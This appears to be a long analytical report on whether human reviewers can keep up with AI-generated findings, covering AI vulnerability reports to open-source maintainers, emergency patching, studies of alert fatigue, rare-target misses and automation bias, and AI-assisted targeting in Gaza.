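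The 3,225 findings reported without review make up 63% of all reports. In May Anthropic said that it sent such reports at the maintainers' request. By November it said that this "also happens" when maintainers ask, which suggests that it now sends some without a request. If 5.8% were false, the same rate as among reviewed findings, maintainers would have about 190 false reports to weed out, and at 20% they would have about 645. Skipping the outside review shortened the review queue but left the checking to maintainers, who were already behind.

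### Errors that appear after checking

Some errors, such as exaggerated severity, only come to light when a firm, a maintainer or a rival researcher checks a finding again. Anthropic reported that, as of May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them.

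The November figures look much better. Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. They agreed least at the top of the scale, where mistakes matter most because critical findings go to the front of the queue. Of the 302 findings Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on 170 and rated 22 medium or low. Across all the findings, the firms lowered Claude's rating 169 times and raised it 56 times.

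The 88% probably overstates how well the model did. It covers only findings in Anthropic's *ledger*, a public list of those it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports serious flaws first, so a finding whose severity the firms lowered is less likely to be on the list.

In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data for deciding which flaws to fix first, so his company gains if customers distrust the model's ratings. He also doesn't say how many entries the comparison covers.

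As a partial check, the dashboard shows that the firms rated about 76% of their findings high or critical, compared with Claude's 77%, so the firms agree with Claude much more than the maintainers do. These are different sets of findings, which may explain some of the gap. Maintainers know how people use their software, as Anthropic acknowledges, but they may also play down their own bugs.

Garrity's inference from withdrawn entries is weaker. He counted 2,736 ledger entries, of which 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate of valid findings, then 91.4%. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it duplicates a known issue or when an edit to its details creates a new entry, so many withdrawn findings may be real. Even if none are, they make up only 9% of the ledger, and many entries had not been independently reviewed.

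He also noticed that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings while the ledger showed 202. This is probably because Anthropic's disclosure policy is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so the ledger should lag behind the dashboard.

His evidence on delay is more convincing. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic says it looks for existing fixes before it writes a report, so either the search missed these or the fixes were made while the reports were waiting. In an earlier case, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Maintainers lose time on such reports even though the findings are accurate.

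Anthropic's duplicates of its own findings surfaced later still. Removing them was the main reason its totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements fell between the October and November updates. Maintainers had received reports of the same flaw more than once, and the published totals had been too high. Nobody would have seen this in the share of valid findings, because a duplicate of a real bug counts as valid.

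### Why so few patches

In June the security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that something about the data was "fishy". He also complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and the ledger partly addresses the complaint. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the finding, so anyone can later confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten it. But nobody can tell from the fingerprint today whether the flaw is real.

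In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic gave three reasons why the number wasn't higher. For many of the flaws, the 90 days its policy allows for a fix had only just begun. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic relies on Claude to spot those patches. Its reports were also adding to the load of maintainers who already had too much to do.

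The first reason can now be checked, because every report sent by 22 May was more than 90 days old by the end of August. On 2 November there were 629 patches in total. Even if all of them were for reports sent by May, they would cover only 39% of those 1,596 reports. Many fixes could still be missing from the count for the second reason, but outsiders can't tell how many. The third reason is consistent with the fall in acknowledgements. A fourth possible explanation is that maintainers looked at some of these flaws and decided they weren't worth fixing.

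Anthropic says a high or critical bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that already have a patch. In May one in seven did, so the average left out the flaws that were taking longer to patch and made patching look faster than it was.

Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source reports. It attributes the difference mainly to ownership, since an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a private exchange of reports first. The comparison is loose because Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. It also doesn't say how many of the more than ten thousand high or critical flaws that its Glasswing partners found in the first month have been fixed.

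### Better reports did not lighten curl's load

Through 2025 and into early 2026, people hoping for a reward sent the curl project more and more junk security reports written with AI. Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, it also left the reporting platform HackerOne for GitHub and email, found that these worked less well, and returned a month later, still without rewards.

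Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes how junk reports then stopped being a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, about the same as or slightly above the share in 2024, before AI reports took off. More of the rest identified ordinary bugs. But reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years.

Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025 and 200 over an equally long period in 2026. At a rate of 15.5%, 31 of the 200 are vulnerabilities. Curl must reject the other 169, which is more than all the reports it received in the 2025 period, and each one usually takes longer to reject than before. The 31 vulnerabilities each need a fix and a public notice. In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects,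 including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

Garrity, citing Stenberg, says that Mythos Preview's five reported findings in curl included one vulnerability, three false positives, and one bug with no security consequences. If those five had been drawn at random from a pool in which 94.2% were valid, three or more would have been false in fewer than one in 500 draws.

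So curl's five findings were probably not typical of those reviewed. One explanation is that researchers have searched curl's code for years, which leaves fewer flaws to find, so a larger share of the same tool's findings there will be wrong. Anthropic's 94.2% is not a reliable forecast for the reports a single project receives.

ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery Outpaces Remediation Efforts* (2026), a summary compiled from news reports, describes a similar surge for the OpenSSL library, from nine vulnerability reports a month to 70. OpenSSL received more than 400 reports in a year, which led to 43 published vulnerabilities. It may have examined and rejected most of the other reports, so the gap between 400 and 43 isn't necessarily a backlog, as ThreatCluster treats it.

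The arrival rate alone is still informative. If OpenSSL's team could handle 20 reports a month, nine a month would put its utilisation at 45%, and the formula would give an average stay of under three days. At 70 a month, the backlog would grow by 50 every month. The team presumably hasn't grown eightfold, so it must be checking faster, rejecting more on sight or falling behind.

Long queues can also make the incoming reports worse. Shubham Shah, a security researcher and co-founder of Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He doesn't expect to keep sending his best work to programmes that cannot distinguish him from someone with no record. If people like him leave, the share of real flaws in the queue falls and checkers find fewer of them per hour. GitHub now requires reporters to prove that a flaw can do harm, which shifts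 some of the checking back to them.

### Patches installed in a hurry

A patch protects users only after they install it, and the number of patches is rising too. In May Anthropic said that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual. Each organisation that uses the software has its own updates to test, and when they arrive faster than it can test them, it can leave known flaws open for longer or test less carefully.

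This happened to PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the history of one flaw goes back to an outside audit in 2024. The PHP security team knew of no way to use it to run code and feared that a fix would break other software. Few developers knew that part of the system well enough, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. In 2026 the security startup Calif built working attacks with help from AI, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*.

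The 2024 decision was a miss at the deciding stage, though it was defensible given what the team knew, and it raised no alarm for two years. Anthropic's "won't fix" findings leave the process in much the same way, and some of those judgements could also become wrong once attackers have better tools. A project that counts only its open reports will miss these cases, but auditing a sample of closed reports might find them.

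The PHP Foundation gave the largest web hosts their fixes before the public release, and Whittaker credits this with helping to prevent a wave of break-ins. Smaller operators had less time, and *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. They had reason to hurry because Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release.

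The mass attacks did not come. In late October SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks alone can't settle that, because either a successful emergency response or an exaggerated threat could explain it. Whittaker thinks luck played a part, because the flaws were hard to exploit, and he warned that many servers remained unpatched.

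In November, after the October fixes, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a further flaw that reopened the same route into a server. Operators who had rushed to install the earlier updates had to update again.

A run of outages in November 2026 drew attention to the risk of installing fixes quickly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) lists them. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had problems on 17 November.

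The American government and the companies say there is no evidence that these outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Several followed software changes. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing over the summer, and Apple blamed an internal update. But Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage and didn't say what the fix was for. Nothing in the account ties either company's failure to flaws found by AI.

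Only the NSA outage has been specifically linked to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems, including at the NSA, to "not come back up". The agency said that an internal network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Grantham-Philips and her colleagues say only that the race to patch flaws found by AI can lead to glitches, and that the PHP work had caused some limited outages and delays.

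The pressure to patch quickly is unlikely to ease. Google has reported that attackers use language models to work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, so releasing a patch also helps attackers target machines that lack it. On the day of the NSA outage, American cyber authorities urged organisations to install another update, for a flaw in the Java programming language that Calif said it had found with the help of AI.

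## Measuring what volume does to reviewers

The calculations so far assume that the human checker has fixed error rates. Real reviewers behave differently as the number of flags grows, and people who run these processes tend to call every such change "fatigue". The term covers four effects that have different causes and can move error rates in opposite directions, so a manager who looks only for tiredness may overlook the one that matters.

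| Effect | What reviewers do | Sign in the process's records | What else could produce that sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time per item | Do less work on each item | Minutes, comments or tests per item fall as arrivals rise | The items have become easier, or the reviewers more practised |
| Alert fatigue | Respond less, or less carefully, as alerts multiply and most prove false | The share of alerts acted on falls as alerts per case rise, especially for repeats | The additional alerts don't deserve a response |
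| Prevalence effect | Miss true items more often when they are rare | Reviewers catch fewer known true items where true items are rare, and raise fewer false alarms there | The true items in that stream are harder to recognise |
| Automation bias | Accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence | Reviewers agree with the machine almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right | Reviewers and machine rely on the same faulty data |

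Measuring the first two signs requires only timestamps and logged decisions, which most ticketing software keeps. For the other two, someone has to determine the correct answer for at least some items independently of the reviewers.

### Less time for each item

In most workplaces, the effect of haste on accuracy is hard to measure because busy weeks differ from quiet ones in other ways too. The US patent office comes closer to an experiment. Its examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman, and the time allowed depends on the field and the examiner's pay grade. In written answers to the US Senate, Wasserman said that each promotion cuts this time by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner at the top of the scale gets about half the hours of one at the bottom.

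Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promoted examiners are also more experienced, but the analysis allows for this, and getting better at recognising good applications would not explain why the additional patents were worse.

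Hurried patent examiners grant too much because the law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time to find a reason for refusal has to let it through. By contrast, a volunteer who can't reproduce a reported software flaw in the time available will probably close the report, so hurried volunteers miss real flaws. Security teams that monitor other companies' networks tend to pass alerts on. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners at seven security operations centres, and one engineer said that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer.

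Anyone who oversees a process should find out what its reviewers do by default when time runs out, and watch whether that outcome becomes more common as the load rises. The default matters most when reviews are very short, like the 20-second checks of proposed targets that journalists have reported from Gaza. The patent study's method also works on ordinary records. It compares the same reviewer before and after a change in the time allowed, so differences between strict and lenient reviewers don't skew the result.

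Software reviewers have cut their effort per item without cutting the number of reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the share of changes formally reviewed by someone other than the author stayed near 80% for changes with no trace of AI use and was typically about eight points lower for the rest. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for changes without traces of AI and to 36% for changes with them.

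Comments are a rough measure of attention. Reviewers may now leave routine remarks to AI tools, and a long change may need fewer comments per line than a short one. The drop in comments on changes without traces of AI is harder to interpret. Some of those changes probably contain unlabelled AI-written code, but reviewers with more to read may also be giving less attention to every change.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes to open-source projects written by a person together with an AI tool closed without explicit review. About two-thirds of these changes came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. These contributors got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. When people worked without AI, the pattern was the reverse, and outsiders waited longer. A project that tracked only its average review time could miss that scrutiny had fallen most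 for the contributors who knew the code least.

### Alerts that no longer get a response

In 2013 attackers stole customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. A detection tool the company had bought months earlier raised an alarm, and the security team in Bangalore passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues introduce their study with this case and suggest that the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the tool.

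Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners before the interviews. Of these, 14 agreed that their monitoring tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One interviewee said that 99% of the alarms were false but that analysts still had to look at them. Others distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from the *benign triggers* that made up about half the alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers.

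One detection rule, for example, finds outdated versions of Java and fires constantly at companies that knowingly run them. Another fired whenever a shop sold a drop table, a piece of furniture, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. A more accurate detector would still raise the Java alerts, because the outdated software is really there. To stop them, the tool would need information about what the company has decided to tolerate. Teams that record "false" and "true but harmless" as separate reasons for closing an alert can see which problem they have. The study doesn't establish how common each is, since the sample is small and the researchers recruited it through senior managers.

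Interviews also can't show how much each additional alert reduces the response. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software displayed reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

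The study compared two explanations for why people become less responsive to alerts. Under *overload*, there is too much to take in and too much of it is uninformative. Under *desensitisation*, people have seen the same alert many times. The results favoured overload. The likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, although desensitisation would predict a decline.

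If each additional reminder cuts the acceptance rate by 30%, adding reminders can reduce the total number a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower the acceptance rate to 14%, so the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit, and a fifth would bring that down to 0.49.

That calculation assumes the additional reminders cause the drop, which a comparison between clinicians can't establish. One result was even in the opposite direction, with clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit nearly twice as likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues also found no effect of workload, but they measured it as patients and visits per year. Annual totals distinguish clinicians who see many patients from those who see few, but they are little help in determining whether the same doctor pays less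 attention on a busy afternoon than on a calm one.

Declining an alert can also be the right decision, especially if it repeats one the clinician considered last month. With more than a million reminders in the data, the researchers did not judge which ones deserved a response. A log of dismissed alerts doesn't show which dismissals were correct either, so a falling response rate shows only that behaviour has changed. Somebody has to examine a sample of the dismissals to find out whether errors have increased.

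Hospital staff say alert fatigue depends on more than the number of alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, they complain most about alerts that interrupt them at the wrong moment or are irrelevant to their role. One interviewee felt no fatigue at all, because the hospital's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. In a log, that ward would look like a case of severe alert fatigue. Volume still seems to play a part. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported feeling less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10.

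### Why rare items are easy to miss

A reviewer who is rested, unhurried and free of irrelevant alerts can still miss true items because they are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of the displays. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when they appeared in 50% of displays, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

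Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among specialists at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of an urban breast-screening service. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in that session.

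The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% against 27%, although that difference could be due to chance. More misses and fewer false alarms suggest that reviewers can still tell cancers from healthy tissue but demand more evidence before they call something suspicious. They move towards the strict end of the same ROC curve. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work that fits this reading, in which prevalence did not change the area under the curve.

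The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and a false alarm would not have sent a healthy woman for more tests. That gave them less reason to hold back from flagging scans, which would also reduce misses. Evans and colleagues reply that people should be more motivated with apparently real patients than in an experiment. They also explain that a perfect comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half the scans in a normal clinic showed cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of healthy scans.

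Searchers seem more likely to miss a target when that *kind* of target is rare, as well as when targets are rare overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of these very rare items and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. A security team whose alerts are often real can therefore still be poor at noticing an unusual attack, and its overall detection rate would not show this.

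Some of the laboratory effect may arise because people who press "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row begin to press it before they have finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, showed that misses fell sharply when searchers could correct their last response. Such slips may matter for triage software in which one keystroke closes an alert. They probably explain little of what Evans and colleagues saw, because their radiologists had to file a report on each scan. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and notes that researchers have also found it in airport screeners and in drivers looking for hazards.

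The evidence from security alerts is weaker. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, had 51 people at an American university, many of them students, judge 50 simulated alarms each. Every alarm was for an account that had logged in from two cities within a suspiciously short time. Half the alarms were false for one group, the most Axelsson thought a security officer would tolerate, and 86% were false for the other.

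| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Median sensitivity | 83% | 86% |
| Average sensitivity | 78% | 69% |
| Average share of alarms judged correctly | 75% | 76% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The fall in precision follows almost entirely from the base rate, so it is weak evidence that false alarms wear people down. The averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second about 23%. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with unchanged accuracy, its precision would have been about 31%, close to the 33% the second group achieved. A manager who sees the share of correct escalations fall after a tool starts raising more alerts should do this calculation before blaming the analysts.

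Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But the second group saw only seven true alarms, so each miss lowered a participant's sensitivity by 14 percentage points, and a study of this size could easily fail to detect a moderate drop. Layman and Roden point out that an earlier experiment with phishing emails found a clear loss only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Many real alert queues have a similar proportion of false alarms.

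The clearest effect was that participants took 37% longer on each alarm when most were false, perhaps because they saw too few real ones to learn what they looked like. If a team that spends 70% of its capacity on alerts slowed by that much, the same number of alerts would push utilisation to about 96%, where queues become long. Unlike rushing, this slowdown would appear in the records as more minutes per item.

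### Accepting the machine's answer

When a tool attaches its own verdict to each item, reviewers can show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept that verdict over contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

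These effects are very large, but the suggestions came from the researchers rather than from a working product. The radiologists in the experiment had just seen ten correct answers in a row, whereas people using a tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans would probably lose trust in it after some weeks.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. This group scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment, and its first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the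 time, compared with 91% in the group given error-free advice. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger than the average effect.

This trial had no group that worked without AI. The physicians with faulty advice were misled on three cases, but they also lacked the correct advice that the others received on those cases, so the 14-point difference combines both effects. To measure automation bias alone, a study has to compare reviewers who see a wrong suggestion with reviewers who see none.

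Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, but the feedback as a whole helped both groups even though the model performed poorly. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* tested mostly nurses, who accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on their own judgement much more than on the AI. Expertise may explain part of the difference, since the dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty and the nurses were reading short general cases.

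An organisation can look for automation bias by comparing how often its reviewers overturn the tool's verdicts with how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a careful check of a random sample shows that the tool errs on 10% of items, and reviewers overturn 2% of its verdicts. Even if every reversal is right, reviewers correct only a fifth of the tool's errors. Many organisations already log reversals, but they can't interpret the reversal rate without an independent estimate of the tool's error rate.

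### How an AI filter splits the work

An AI filter that sorts items into flagged and rejected creates two review jobs with very different base rates. In the original code example, 15% of the flagged pieces have a flaw, but only 100 of the 94,150 rejected pieces do, or about one in 940. Some trials of AI in breast screening have sorted scans similarly and given fewer human readings to the low-scoring ones.

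True items are common enough in the flagged pile that reviewers keep looking for them. The greater danger there is that a reviewer confirms a false flag because the machine raised it. In the rejected pile, true items are extremely rare and the machine has already rejected them, so the prevalence effect and automation bias both make reviewers more likely to miss them.

Checking the whole rejected pile also takes a long time. If reviewers spent one minute on each piece and missed 30% of the flaws, the miss rate of Wolfe's participants when targets appeared 1% of the time, they would need about 1,570 hours to find 70 flaws. Their true miss rate would probably be higher, since flaws in this pile are ten times rarer than Wolfe's targets. A better filter makes the job harder. If the tool caught 99% of flaws rather than 90%, only 10 would remain among some 94,000 rejected pieces, and a reviewer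 could work for weeks without seeing one.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how reviewers handle the emails an AI flags and the ones it clears. He works for Microsoft, which sells the tool he tested. It sorts emails that employees have reported as possible *phishing*, which are messages that try to trick the reader into giving away passwords or money. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without AI on emails in random order. A second group of 56 saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged placed first. The researchers planted two wrong verdicts in every queue, one flagging a harmless email and one clearing a phishing email.

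| What the AI did | Analysts who saw its verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a malicious email | 88% agreed | 82% called it malicious |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | 54% were fooled | 48% called it malicious |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | 86% agreed | 65% called it harmless |
| Wrongly cleared a malicious email | 46% were fooled | 17% called it harmless |

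The AI's verdict made no significant difference on emails it had flagged. Analysts who saw the verdict spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, so they don't seem to have simply agreed with the flags. They followed the AI much more readily when it had cleared an email, and they missed nearly three times as many wrongly cleared malicious emails as the control group.

Automation bias may not explain all of this. The AI's ordering left only one malicious email among the last 20, so analysts may also have stopped expecting to find any. Comparing the miss rates with those of a third group, which saw the same order without verdicts, would help separate the two explanations. But Bono compares them only with the control group, whose emails came in random order.

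Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the AI clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. The product already works this way, and skipping those emails accounts for most of the gain he measured, up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails caught per minute of work. That is a reasonable use of scarce time, but people who mostly agree with the AI still catch some of its errors. Participants learned that about 95% of the tool's "not malicious" verdicts are correct, so about 50 of every 1,000 cleared emails are malicious, and all 50 get through if nobody reviews them. At the trial's rates, analysts who saw the verdict would catch 27 of them and raise about 133 false alarms, while analysts who didn't see it would catch about 41 but raise more than 330.

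Showing the verdict cuts false alarms by more than half but also lets more attacks through. The best arrangement depends on how much damage a successful attack does. Ulvila and Gaffney made the same argument about thresholds.

In the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), people who work in security operations ranked overreliance on language models as a bigger concern than the models' tendency to make things up. Earlier studies of such teams had mostly recorded complaints about false positives, but these interviewees were more concerned about attacks that a trusted model might miss, so one wanted developers to tune the models towards false positives. Many intended to adopt the models anyway because of competitive pressure.

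### When output doubles and reverts don't rise

The strongest evidence that higher volume need not harm quality comes from an unnamed software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from an average of 21 code changes a month to 44. The changes also got longer, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

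The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

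Because total volume tripled, these percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviewed. Of every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. For each of those 100 changes, there were about 3.1 in April 2026, or 310 in total, and about 99 of them had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

Yet quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, fell slightly across the company. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to fix a bug in the same project than to add a feature there. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It may also be that much of the lost human review had been catching little, or that the AI reviewers caught as much.

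Reverts, though, only count errors that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and decided to undo. They are a good measure of changes that crash the product on release day, but a poor one of security weaknesses that cause no trouble until an attacker finds them, like the PHP flaw that stayed open for two years after an audit. Engineers also often repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at the company, while changes of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they can't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs faster or repairing new ones.

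A stable share also hides growth in the total. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold even though the share fell. For users, the number of faulty releases in a month matters more than the rate per change.

Suppose that before AI a company makes 1,000 changes a month, reverts 2% of them and misses a flaw in another 1%. With AI it makes 2,000 changes a month but reviews them less carefully, and it misses a flaw in 2%. It still reverts 2%, so the quality report doesn't change, but the number of hidden flaws entering the product each month has risen from 10 to 40. The study doesn't show that this happened, but the revert figures would look the same if it had.

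He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts, merges and quick fixes do not capture defects, incidents or the cost of maintaining the code later. They also describe the company as unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. They advise companies that set output targets to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

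## Judging review from outside in Gaza and Iran

Armies don't let researchers read their logs, as the software company whose output doubled did, or publish running totals, as Anthropic does. When a military uses AI to help choose targets, it keeps secret how many proposals it had, how long anyone looked at each one and why reviewers rejected some. Israeli and American officials have answered criticism by stressing that people make the decisions. That is true whether someone investigates a target for a week or approves it with a single click, so an investigator, legislator or journalist has to find out which happened.

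Five questions help in judging review from outside. Outsiders rarely get the records in the middle column of this table, but the evidence in the last column often gives part of the answer.

| Question | Records that would answer it | What outsiders can use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| How many candidates were there? | Proposals, approvals and rejections per day | Official strike totals and interviews |
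| How much time did each get? | The times at which reviewers opened and closed each file | Strike totals divided by the likely number of staff |
| What could the reviewer check? | The file as the reviewer saw it, and the rules for refusing | Reviewers' own accounts |
| Was the evidence independent of the machine's? | The origin of each item in the file | Known mistakes, and whether one faulty source explains them |
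| Who followed up the outcome? | Assessments made after the strike, and corrections to the database | Satellite images, survivors and human rights investigators |

### Who the witnesses are

In October 2023 Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and kidnapped about 240, and Israel began bombing Gaza. Most of what outsiders know about AI in that campaign comes from two investigations. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published that November, described Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to strike. In April, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described a system that rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant.

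Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies on the same six accounts, which he shared with the newspaper. Outlets that later repeated the figures added no witnesses, so their articles are not independent evidence. The Guardian did add accounts from people who described earlier wars, when officers discussed each name and a legal adviser signed it off.

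Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected to the use of unnamed sources in a comment beneath *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the war crimes researcher Elliott's analysis of the reports. Cox thinks scholars should treat such coverage with extreme caution. But some of the witnesses defend what they describe, so they have little reason to make it sound careless. Abraham has said, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, that some of his sources see nothing wrong with what they did. B., the officer behind several of the most quoted remarks, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

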